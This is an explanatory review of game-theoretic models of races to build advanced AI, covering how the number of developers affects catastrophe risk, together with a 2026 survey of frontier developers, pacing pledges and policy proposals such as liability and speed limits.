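*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) is an early model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first AI, and each chooses how much care to take, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Taking more care slows a team down. Only one team succeeds, and the chance of disaster is one minus that team's level of care.

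The team with the highest score wins, and a team's score is its capability minus its care. Capabilities are random and spread evenly between 0 and M, so when M is high, skill matters more than cutting corners. Suppose every team thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster, and no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Each of N teams then chooses a care level of M/N, or complete care if M is at least N. When M is 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams, 67% with three and 80% with five. The risk rises because care benefits a team only if it wins, and a team with more rivals wins less often.

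More teams can reduce the risk if each knows its own capability and skill matters a lot. A team with capability c then chooses a care level of c/N, up to complete care. When M is 1, the chance of disaster rises from 67% with two teams to 83% with five. When M is 10, it falls from 1.3% to 0.5%, because the most capable team wins, and the best of five is more likely than the best of two to be far enough ahead to choose complete care.

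### When two developers are the worst case

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models a race to develop a technology that could cause a catastrophe, such as the atomic bomb, which Manhattan Project scientists feared in 1942 might ignite the atmosphere. It finds that two competitors behave more recklessly than three or more.

Each developer chooses how powerful to make its technology. If any of them exceeds an unknown limit, a catastrophe hits them all. Otherwise, they compete for a prize, and a developer whose technology has power x wins with a probability proportional to x^a. The exponent a measures how decisive a small advantage is. A lone developer is certain to win, so it takes no risk.

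In equilibrium, all the developers choose technology of the same strength. Only the strongest technology determines the risk, so a developer with a weaker one could catch up without adding to the danger. The developer most eager to win therefore sets the level for everyone. Maximum recklessness is always an equilibrium, since nobody gains by being careful alone, but Polborn focuses on the safest equilibrium.

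With N equal developers, making a technology 1% stronger raises its owner's chance of winning by about a(N − 1)/N² percentage points. This is 0.25a points with two developers and 0.16a with five. But a catastrophe is just as bad for a developer with more rivals. Extra rivals therefore reduce the benefit of taking slightly more risk by more than they reduce the downside.

The table shows the chance of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium, assuming that a catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good and that the risk is proportional to strength.

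| Number of developers | Small advantages matter little (a = 3) | Small advantages matter a lot (a = 30) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 40% |
| 5 | 4.7% | 38% |
| 10 | 3.4% | 34% |

Additional rivals make this race safer, but slowly. Polborn's own formula gives a steeper fall, to 21% with ten developers when a is 30, because it rules out only small increases in strength. At that level, a developer could make its technology 10% stronger and raise its chance of winning from 10% to 66%, which would be worth the extra danger.

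The result requires that no developer would give up surviving without the prize for a 50-50 gamble between winning and catastrophe. If developers were more willing to gamble, a third one could increase the risk. In the model, every technology also has the same hidden limit, so ten developers at a given strength are no more dangerous than one. If each developer's technology could fail for its own reasons, every additional developer would add some danger.

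### Dividing the industry's resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) suggests the opposite. It models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, the industry puts more of it into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a disaster.

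There is also a critical number of firms above which a firm's expected value from someone achieving AGI turns from positive to negative. Firms race even above that number. In an account by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but whether it makes AGI more dangerous depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. With few firms, extra resources can make development safer, because firms spend some of them on safety. Dziuda therefore suggests both limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. The Harris School of Public Policy also reports that a cautious public project could improve safety, partly by encouraging private firms to slow down. An additional developer does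 not necessarily make the race worse if its aims differ from the others'.

### What one month of delay has to be worth

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the pressure to race. The model covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer devotes a fixed 5% of its computing power to safety research and chooses what share to use for making its models more capable. Safety knowledge accumulates with time, so a slower developer knows more about safety when it reaches a given level of capability.

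A catastrophe at any developer destroys what all of them would have earned. If no catastrophe occurs, one developer wins a commercial prize, and the others survive but earn less. Arriving early improves a developer's chances of winning the prize but doesn't guarantee it.

Gan calculates how much one more month of delay must reduce the hazard (the accumulated rate of catastrophe) before a developer will accept it. With N equal developers, this hurdle is

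Nr + κ(N − 1)w/(w + N).

Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much arriving earlier improves the odds of winning, and w is the prize divided by what a developer keeps if it survives without winning. If a rule slowed every developer equally, the hurdle would be only r.

The formula has three parts. The first is r, because a developer that waits a month receives its earnings a month later. The second is (N − 1)r, because the developer counts only its own share of the hazard that its speed creates. The third comes from the contest, because a developer that speeds up takes some of its rivals' chances of winning. For three developers in the main example, the parts are 0.25%, 0.5% and 7.5% a month, or about 8.3% in total.

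| | Hurdle, per month | Computing power used for capability research | Length of the takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| 2 developers | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 developers | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 developers | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| 5 developers | 12.5% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

With N set to 1, the formula gives the same hurdle as the common rule, so going from one developer to two raises the chance of catastrophe by 47 percentage points. A third developer adds 22 points and a fourth adds 6. A fifth adds nothing because developers already spend everything they can on capability research.

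The contest and the shared hazard make each other worse, because a developer that counts only a third of the hazard gives three times as much weight to every private benefit of speed, including a better chance of winning. With three developers, the chance of catastrophe would be 12% if arriving early did not help a developer win. It would be 33% if they still competed for the prize but each counted the full hazard that its own research created. Removing the contest closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule if it happens before developers count the full hazard, but only 39% if it happens afterward.

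### How far to trust the numbers

These figures describe a scenario and do not estimate the real risk. The 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that three racing developers would spend half their computing power on capability research, and chooses κ to produce that result. The contest is large because nothing else in the model explains such a fast race, so its size is not evidence of how strongly real developers compete.

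If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the share of the gap due to the contest, averaged over the two orders of removal, falls from 65% to 44%. If that chance is below about 12%, discounting and the shared hazard alone would make developers go faster than Gan assumes.

The benefit of delay also depends on safety knowledge growing over time. Without that growth, a slower takeoff would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule would not slow development. The model leaves out the possibility that developers learn about dangers mainly by using the technology.

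The table is based on the assumption that total danger at a given speed does not depend on the number of developers, so each of five accounts for a fifth of it. Gan also considers the case where each developer adds a fixed amount of danger. The hurdle is then 7.5% a month with two developers, 8.3% with three, 8.0% with four and 7.5% with five. Beyond three, each developer becomes slightly more willing to wait. Total danger still rises with each added developer, up to the five considered, because a catastrophe could start in more places.

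### Pledges, common rules and competition law

If only one developer slows down, the risk falls much less than under a rule that slows all of them. If one of the three slowed to the coordinated pace, its rivals would cut the share of their computing power used for research from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that a common rule would achieve.

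When all developers start at the same pace and one slows slightly, the others slow too only if w is greater than N(N − 2). This threshold is 0 with two developers, 3 with three, 8 with four and 15 with five. Gan sets w at 3, so a developer that slows slightly would make a single rival slow down, but could make three or more rivals speed up. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic, and find that a firm's credible commitment to caution can lead its competitors to slow down.

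A common rule raises problems under competition law because it is an agreement between competitors. Gan distinguishes standards for safety and the pace of research from agreements on prices or output. The US Justice Department already weighs the benefits and harms of some research ventures and standards agreements instead of prohibiting them outright. But the model has no prices or customers, so it cannot show that an exemption for developers would be harmless.

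Six AI and chip companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. They agreed to safety controls and audits but set no limit on how fast they develop AI, so the accord would not change the hurdle in Gan's model. Raising every developer's spending on safety from 5% to 25% of its computing power would lower the chance of catastrophe only to 54%, because developers would respond by racing faster.

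In the model, the number of developers would not matter if they all published every advance in capability immediately. No developer could get ahead, and each one's research would affect the danger for everyone equally, so all would choose the coordinated pace. In practice, developers publish late and leave much out, and what they publish also helps foreign rivals, which the model omits.

### When the size of the disaster does not matter

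Tan argues that even an enormous shared danger will not slow a race. Suppose a developer can deploy an AI system at a cost I. The system is safe with probability q, in which case it brings the first developer to deploy it a value V and its rival nothing. Otherwise, both developers lose D. The expected payoff is

qV − (1 − q)D − I

for the developer that goes first, and

−(1 − q)D

for the other. Going first is better whenever V exceeds I/q. The loss D does not affect this comparison because it appears in both payoffs, which Tan calls the cancellation effect.

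Suppose I is 100, q is 90% and D is 1,000. The developers deploy as soon as V reaches 111, even though the first to deploy then expects to lose money. Counting its own losses from a disaster, deployment is profitable for that developer only when V is above 222. A planner who counted both developers' losses would wait until V reached 333. If D were 10,000, the developers would still deploy at 111, but the break-even value would rise to 1,222 and the planner's threshold to 2,333. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of values at which developers deploy at an expected loss, which widens as the disaster gets larger.

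A developer that thinks its rival is less careful has an even stronger reason to go first. If it gives its own system a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's 85%, its trigger falls from 111 to 56, and a larger disaster lowers it further. Tan proposes making whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for 2D, but acknowledges that no company could pay twice the cost of a global catastrophe. Tan also proposes guaranteeing the loser part of the prize. In this example, a share of one third would raise the trigger to the planner's 333.

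Tan claims that the cancellation effect holds for any number of developers, since D appears in everyone's payoff, but leaves the formal analysis to later work. The arithmetic supports the claim in a winner-take-all race between equals, where the trigger is 111 whether there are two developers or ten. The planner's trigger would rise to 667 with five developers, but only because more developers would suffer the loss. If most of the damage fell on the public, adding developers would not change the planner's trigger much.

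The argument assumes that if one developer holds back, another will deploy an equally risky system at once. Suppose V is 150. Deploying first then brings an expected loss of 65, deploying second a loss of 100, and nobody loses anything if nobody deploys. A developer should therefore go first only if it thinks there is more than a 65% chance that some rival will. If rivals act independently, the chance reaches that level when each of four rivals has about a 23% chance of deploying, or each of nine has about an 11% chance. More developers can make the race harder to stop because each has to trust more rivals, even though the 65% threshold stays the same.

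Tan describes the theory as a real-options model, but its triggers come from comparing payoffs at the moment of deployment and do not depend on how much V fluctuates. Tan leaves it to future research to value the option to wait, so the model does not measure how much of the option's value a race destroys.

### When danger restrains both firms

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that a large enough danger can stop a race between two firms. Each firm can change its speed at any time, including pausing and restarting. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm at full speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, there is a chance of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits.

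If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium, but the firms can keep pace with safety research. In between, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Suppose profits would grow by 4% a year if both firms raced, but by 2% if both kept pace with safety research. Both would then prefer the slower pace if racing carried a constant chance of disaster above 2% a year, but each would hold back only if it expected the other to do the same.

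A firm that pauses while its rival continues does not by itself reduce the danger, which depends only on the more advanced firm. But the rival, now in the lead, can reduce the danger by pausing too, and it will do so to protect its own profits if a disaster is likely enough. Developers in Tan's model cannot rely on a rival to respond this way, because a single deployment determines the outcome.

Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress for a time, because one firm can build a larger lead before the other responds. Fudenberg and Koh do not model a third firm. With three firms, if one paused, the danger would depend on the other two, so each of them would also have to trust the other to stop.

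Competition can even make firms wait too long. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release an AI system now or test it privately first. A firm that releases early gains a larger market share, but its rival learns from the result whether the technology is safe. A firm can also withdraw a system that proves unsafe, which most of these models don't allow.

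For a given advantage from releasing early, the outcome depends on how likely the technology is to be unsafe. At lower probabilities, the firms may release too early because each fears losing customers. As the probability rises, each would rather let the other find out whether the technology is safe, and fewer release early than would maximise their combined profit. When the probability is very high, neither releases early, and competition makes no difference. Premature release is also more likely when the firms use similar technology.

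### Experiments with people and language models

In Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 338 people played technology companies in two-player races. In each round, a player chose Safe, which advanced the company by 1 step, or Unsafe, which advanced it by 1.5 steps and paid more. A race lasted at least five rounds, and the company in front at the end won a large prize. But the winner might then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was proportional to how often the winner had chosen Unsafe, reaching 10%, 60% or 90% if it had always done so.

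Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. A separate test of players' attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. Later analysis suggested that players responded to each other. If a player was level with the opponent and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high when the opponent had just chosen Unsafe as when the opponent had chosen Safe. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks.

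Every race in the experiment had two players, so the results cannot show how people respond to additional rivals, or whether they would have been more careful with no rival. The setback also affected only the winner, whereas in most of the models a disaster harms everyone.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game and extended it to as many as five players. Two small OpenAI models played a total of 180 races in groups of three, four and five.

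| Number of players | Unsafe choices, GPT-5-nano | Unsafe choices, GPT-5.4-nano | Payoff to each player from a round in which all choose Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 84% | 0.33 |
| 4 | 27% | 87% | 0 |
| 5 | 22% | 84% | −0.20 |

Neither model became steadily more or less reckless as the group grew. Even a clear trend would have been hard to interpret, because larger groups also had lower payoffs and longer instructions, as Pham and colleagues point out. With five players, each player lost money in a round where everyone was careful.

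The wording of the instructions mattered far more than the number of players. Telling GPT-5.4-nano that it represented a cautious executive reduced its Unsafe choices from about 84% to 3%. It is also unclear how well such models follow the game. Pham and colleagues found that another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. These experiments show how particular models respond to particular instructions, and provide little evidence about companies.

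### Why the models disagree about further developers

In the models that give figures for both one developer and several, the first rival does the most damage. In the simplest case of Armstrong and colleagues' model, it raises the chance of disaster from zero to 50%, and three more rivals add another 30 percentage points. In Polborn's model, the first rival creates all the danger, and in Gan's it adds more than all later rivals combined. Tan's trigger drops with the first rival and stays the same with more, as in the simplest winner-take-all race.

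Polborn and Gan disagree about further rivals even though their contests work in much the same way. In both models, the gain from slightly more speed or strength, relative to what the developer would lose in a catastrophe, is proportional to

(N − 1)w/(N(N + w)).

When w is 3, as in Gan's example, this is 0.30 with two developers, 0.33 with three, 0.32 with four and 0.30 with five. When w is 1 or less, as Polborn assumes, adding developers beyond the second never raises it. But in Gan's main version, each developer counts only 1/N of the hazard, which multiplies the results by N. The figures for w = 3 become 0.60, 1.00, 1.29 and 1.50, so each new rival makes everyone race harder.

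This multiplication is reasonable if the total danger stays the same however many developers share it. If each new developer adds a separate danger, developers have as much reason as before to be careful about their own systems, but more systems could fail. If all the systems would fail for the same reason, as in Polborn's model, another equally cautious developer adds no danger.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that adding firms increases the danger when the firms split a fixed pool of resources. In Gan's model, by contrast, each new developer brings its own computing power. A merger and the entry of a well-funded newcomer can therefore have different effects, even if they leave the industry with the same number of developers.

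## How many frontier AI developers are there, and what does the number imply?

In late 2026 there are three, five or about ten frontier AI developers, depending on whether one counts those with the best public models, those with the most computing power, or everyone within some months of the leaders.

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on 9 November, beating the previous record of 169 set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 in October, the closest Google had come to the frontier since February (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

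The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked the developers in a similar order on 27 October. On its index, Anthropic's best model scored 58, OpenAI's 57 and Google's 50. The top five models all came from Anthropic and OpenAI, so a stricter count of frontier developers would include only those two.

A looser count is also defensible, because no developer leads at everything. Of the nine tests in that index, Anthropic led four and OpenAI two, while Google, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot led one each. Users see even less difference between developers. *AI大模型周榜* (IT之家, 2026) reports blind votes for 16 to 22 November in which Google came first, Meta fourth and Anthropic seventh, and the best Chinese model was 22nd. But the ratings imply that users would prefer Google's model to Anthropic's only about 53% of the time, and to the Chinese model about 56%.

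### The developers a few months behind

Many of the followers publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so anyone can download and run the models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the time since a closed public model first reached the same score. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Several earlier open models had trailed by two to six months when they came out.

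The gap between the best open and closed models depends on the test. In September, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put it at about four months. In cybersecurity, Mantell and Stewart found a gap of six to seven months. When Artificial Analysis switched to harder tests in October, most of them with private questions or answers, the best open model went from 3 points behind to 12.

Ranking developers by computing power gives a different list. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates how much computing power the top five developers could use at the end of 2025, in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip.

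| Developer | Artificial Analysis score, 27 October 2026 | Computing power, end of 2025 (H100 equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 58 | 1 million or more |
| OpenAI | 57 | 1.7 million |
| Google DeepMind | 50 | Perhaps just under 2 million |
| Moonshot | 46 | – |
| DeepSeek | 32 | – |
| Zhipu | 32 | – |
| Meta | – | Probably less than OpenAI |
| xAI | – | 0.6–0.7 million |

Adding Amazon and Alibaba brings the number of developers to ten. The five developers with computing estimates together probably had less than half of the world's operating AI chips. The figures for Google and Meta are the least certain, because both companies also use their chips for advertising and other business.

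Revenue is more concentrated. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that it had passed $65 billion by August, and describes an "OpenAI-Anthropic duopoly" that other developers were starting to challenge. As evidence, the paper notes that Fireworks, a company that runs open models for customers, was processing twice as many tokens (pieces of text) a day as OpenAI's service for programmers had in March. That comparison leaves out ChatGPT, and OpenAI's volume may have grown a great deal between March and August.

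All the capability rankings are limited to public models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed three unreleased models in December, dating from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI also had an unreleased model in November. Two developers whose public models rank equally could therefore have unreleased models that are months apart in capability.

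### How easily could the number grow?

Staying at the frontier keeps getting more expensive. Epoch AI cites testimony from OpenAI's president that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Total investment in AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year. Epoch AI also reports in *AI scaling* that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so it more than triples each year.

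Yet training one leading model costs far less than these sums suggest. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, 机器之心 reports. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours. At $3 an hour, that is roughly $200 million, or less than half a per cent of OpenAI's computing budget for the year. xAI's Colossus 1 data centre could perform that many operations in ten days.

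Dozens of companies and governments could raise $200 million, but most of them would not know how to train such a model. Anthropic learned to train efficiently by running many experiments, whose cost is not included in the figure for one model. That figure may also be too low for the very best models. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that a claim about "most" models leaves room for the strongest ones to have used more.

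But methods usually spread faster than data centres do. backslashN worries that falling compute requirements undermine plans for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips, since a smaller, unmonitored cluster might soon be enough. A government that wanted to keep the number of developers low would face the same problem.

Downloadable models add users much faster than they add developers. Someone who downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro can modify it and sell services based on it, but does not gain the ability to train its successor. For some dangers, this distinction hardly matters. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which GLM 5.3, a downloadable model from Zhipu, broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Anyone with a suitable computer could misuse a downloadable model of that strength, whether there are three developers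 or ten.

Other forces may shrink the group. Epoch AI expects Anthropic and OpenAI to consolidate the market, because their revenue lets them buy chips faster than anyone else. If the two had 20% of the world's computing power and grew it a third faster than the world did, they would have about 80% within five years. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of its sister site from xAI for up to $15 billion a year. xAI is still a developer and is expanding the sister site, but it now earns money by supplying computing power to a competitor.

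### Three, five or ten

The next table applies the earlier models to these counts and shows the option premium as a share of the premium a developer would have with no rivals. The first column of results uses Grenadier's shared market in the running example, and the others use races for a single prize. Two of these races have hidden progress and follow Gorno and Iachan. Their figures describe the long run and assume that a product's average yearly improvement is either 50% or 4% of its typical random swing.

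| Number of developers | Shared market | One prize, hidden progress | One prize, hidden and very erratic progress | One prize, identical rivals, everything visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 18% | 96% | 0 |
| 5 | 8% | 11% | 92% | 0 |
| 10 | 4% | 7% | 83% | 0 |

We can infer very little about how much of the premium survives from the number of developers alone, because the choice of column matters far more than the choice of row. Going from three developers to ten removes between a half and three-quarters of the remaining premium in the first two columns, but for any given number of developers, the share that survives can be anywhere from nothing to nearly everything.

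The lost premium also matters less to society in the shared market than in a race for one prize. Competition in the shared market removes only excess delay, whereas a race removes delay that society would have wanted.

### Is the prize shared?

Several developers now sell similar services, and customers switch between them. Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol came within 4 points of the leading model at about an eighth of the cost per task. This looks like a market in which rivals divide the sales and a lead in capability does not keep other developers out.

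The whole prize could go to one developer if the first to automate its own research pulled permanently ahead. Developers take this possibility seriously. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes for Anthropic that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", meaning AI systems that build better AI systems without people in control. A developer that expects such a lead has reason to race now, even though several developers share today's market.

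Whether an advantage can be copied matters as much as whether the prize can be split. If Moonshot reaches a public score 93 days after Anthropic does, Anthropic gives up most of its advantage by waiting much longer than that. Chips are harder to copy. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that 72% of the computing power delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. Whoever already holds scarce chips keeps a premium, like the owner of the last building sites in a city, and developers that have to rent chips pay that premium. xAI's income from Colossus 1 may be an example.

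### What visible progress would change

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that the world cannot see what happens inside AI laboratories. If rivals cannot see it either, and progress is hard to predict, this secrecy may preserve some reason to wait.

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the training that turns it into an assistant. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki as acknowledging that publication gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Kaplan replied with Anthropic's record twelve days later.

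The theory makes two opposite predictions about such openness. Seeing exactly how far a rival has progressed destroys the premium in a race between equals, but in the models of Fudenberg and Koh, Novy-Marx and Steg, it also helps two firms restrain each other. Openness therefore helps most when developers have also agreed on what to do with the information. Pachocki proposed such an agreement, in which each developer would adopt common limits and would not cross one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but warns that limits based on loss alone have drawbacks. For example, loss leaves out whatever a model learns in later training.

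### Data centres and decisive steps

A frontier developer makes two very different kinds of irreversible decision, and a different count applies to each.

A frontier AI developer can add computing power in fairly small steps. Even Colossus 1 held only about 2% of the AI chips in operation at the end of 2025. The developer's main risk is uncertainty about demand, which it shares with its rivals, as in the Cournot and competitive models. With at least five large buyers, those models apply reasonably well, but not perfectly. In the equal-cost model, the smallest firm should build first while the largest waits. But OpenAI, one of the largest developers, roughly quadrupled its computing power in 2025 while the world's tripled, so developers must differ in ways that model leaves out.

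Releasing a much more capable model, or using it for AI research inside the company, is a single step that a developer cannot take gradually while watching how the price responds. If the step is dangerous, the unilateralist's curse applies, and the chance that at least one developer wrongly goes ahead rises with the number of developers.

The relevant count for such a step is the number of developers who could take it before the wait ends, and a longer wait raises that number. Judging by public models, only the leader's closest rivals could take the step within two weeks, but Moonshot could also take it within three months and Amazon within six. This is partly why a long wait is harder to sustain alone than a short one.

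### What developers say about waiting

In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must slow the improvement of their models so that work on the risks can keep up. He blamed commercial incentives for a race to the bottom, but also warned that declining to build AI could leave it to authoritarian powers.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei admits to a tension in Anthropic's strategy. The company hopes others will follow its example on safety, and it has more influence when it is ahead, but "being ahead also accelerates the field". He still considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. He proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, outside evaluators inside each company and limits on speed.

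Under the speed limit described in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), a company that had trained a new frontier model would wait 60 to 90 days before using it for its own AI research. Anthropic has unilaterally promised to wait 14 days. According to the wording quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), the promise applies only to models that advance the frontier of capabilities. Häggström considers the 14-day period absurdly short.

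The difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 days fits the theory. A developer that waits alone loses ground to its rivals, while a law that binds all of them leaves their order unchanged. But the figures do not measure how much competition shortens delays, because Anthropic calls its 14 days an experiment and a first small step, and it might have started with a short period even without rivals.

Anthropic also delayed its training plans, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, says the delay lasted at least six weeks, from November to January. Some unilateral waiting therefore happens, at least by a company that was leading on the main indices.

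Gould and Bostock use a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate that a 60-day wait after each new model would delay superintelligence by 126 days in total, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Both delays are shorter than the "extra year or two" Amodei had hoped for in September.

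A total delay of 37 days is much shorter than Moonshot's lag of 93 days, but a delay of 126 days is longer. This suggests that American developers bound by a 60-day rule could lose their lead over a Chinese developer that did not wait. The comparison is rough because it compares a forecast about superintelligence with test scores of public models, and because Chinese developers have far fewer chips for automating research.

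### Would fewer developers be better?

Based on a race model, Dziuda suggests limiting the number of developers. Each developer would then have fewer rivals to fear, and fewer developers would have to agree to a common rule.

Having few developers does not by itself produce well-timed delay, because even a lone developer could ignore harm to outsiders, as the monopolist did. Liability addresses that harm directly. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that AI companies should pay for the harm they cause when they fail to take reasonable care, and that new legislation should not weaken this duty. However, a developer that took reasonable care but still caused harm would pay nothing, so such liability is weaker than a charge equal to the full expected damage. Amodei and Mowshowitz agree that liability is not enough without regulation.

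Concentration would also give a few companies control over a technology that many people depend on. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, compares the situation to the early web, when one company tried to control how everyone reached it. Its report describes speech models for the Māori language and crop diagnosis that works without an internet connection, both built by people who would have had little to offer a large commercial developer. The quickest way to reduce the number of competitors would be to ban the release of model weights. Mozilla reports that policymakers in Washington debated such a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

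There might also be less scrutiny. Researchers needed no special access to show that GLM 5.3 could attack Firefox, because they could download the model. With a closed model, outsiders learn what its developer chooses to show them. Amodei's proposal to give evaluators the same access as employees would reduce this problem, and it would be easier to carry out at three companies than at ten.

Competition for recruits can even spread caution between companies. Amodei writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. This works only if other companies are competing for the same people. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but doubts that its benefit outweighs the harm, because a company that races to set an example also gives the others a reason to race.

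The hardest objection to answer is that merging all US developers into one would still leave a rival in China. In most of the race models, the first rival does more damage than any later one. Going from ten developers to two would then gain much less than going from two to one, and no single government can bring about that last step.

Amodei and his critics disagree about how much time the American lead leaves for precautions. Mowshowitz reads Amodei as saying that the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions, especially if export controls keep advanced chips out of China. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years, and that the lead is far shorter than that. Lifland would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that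 it is serious, and then try to negotiate a slowdown in both countries. If China refused, American developers would resume, as slowly as they could without falling behind.
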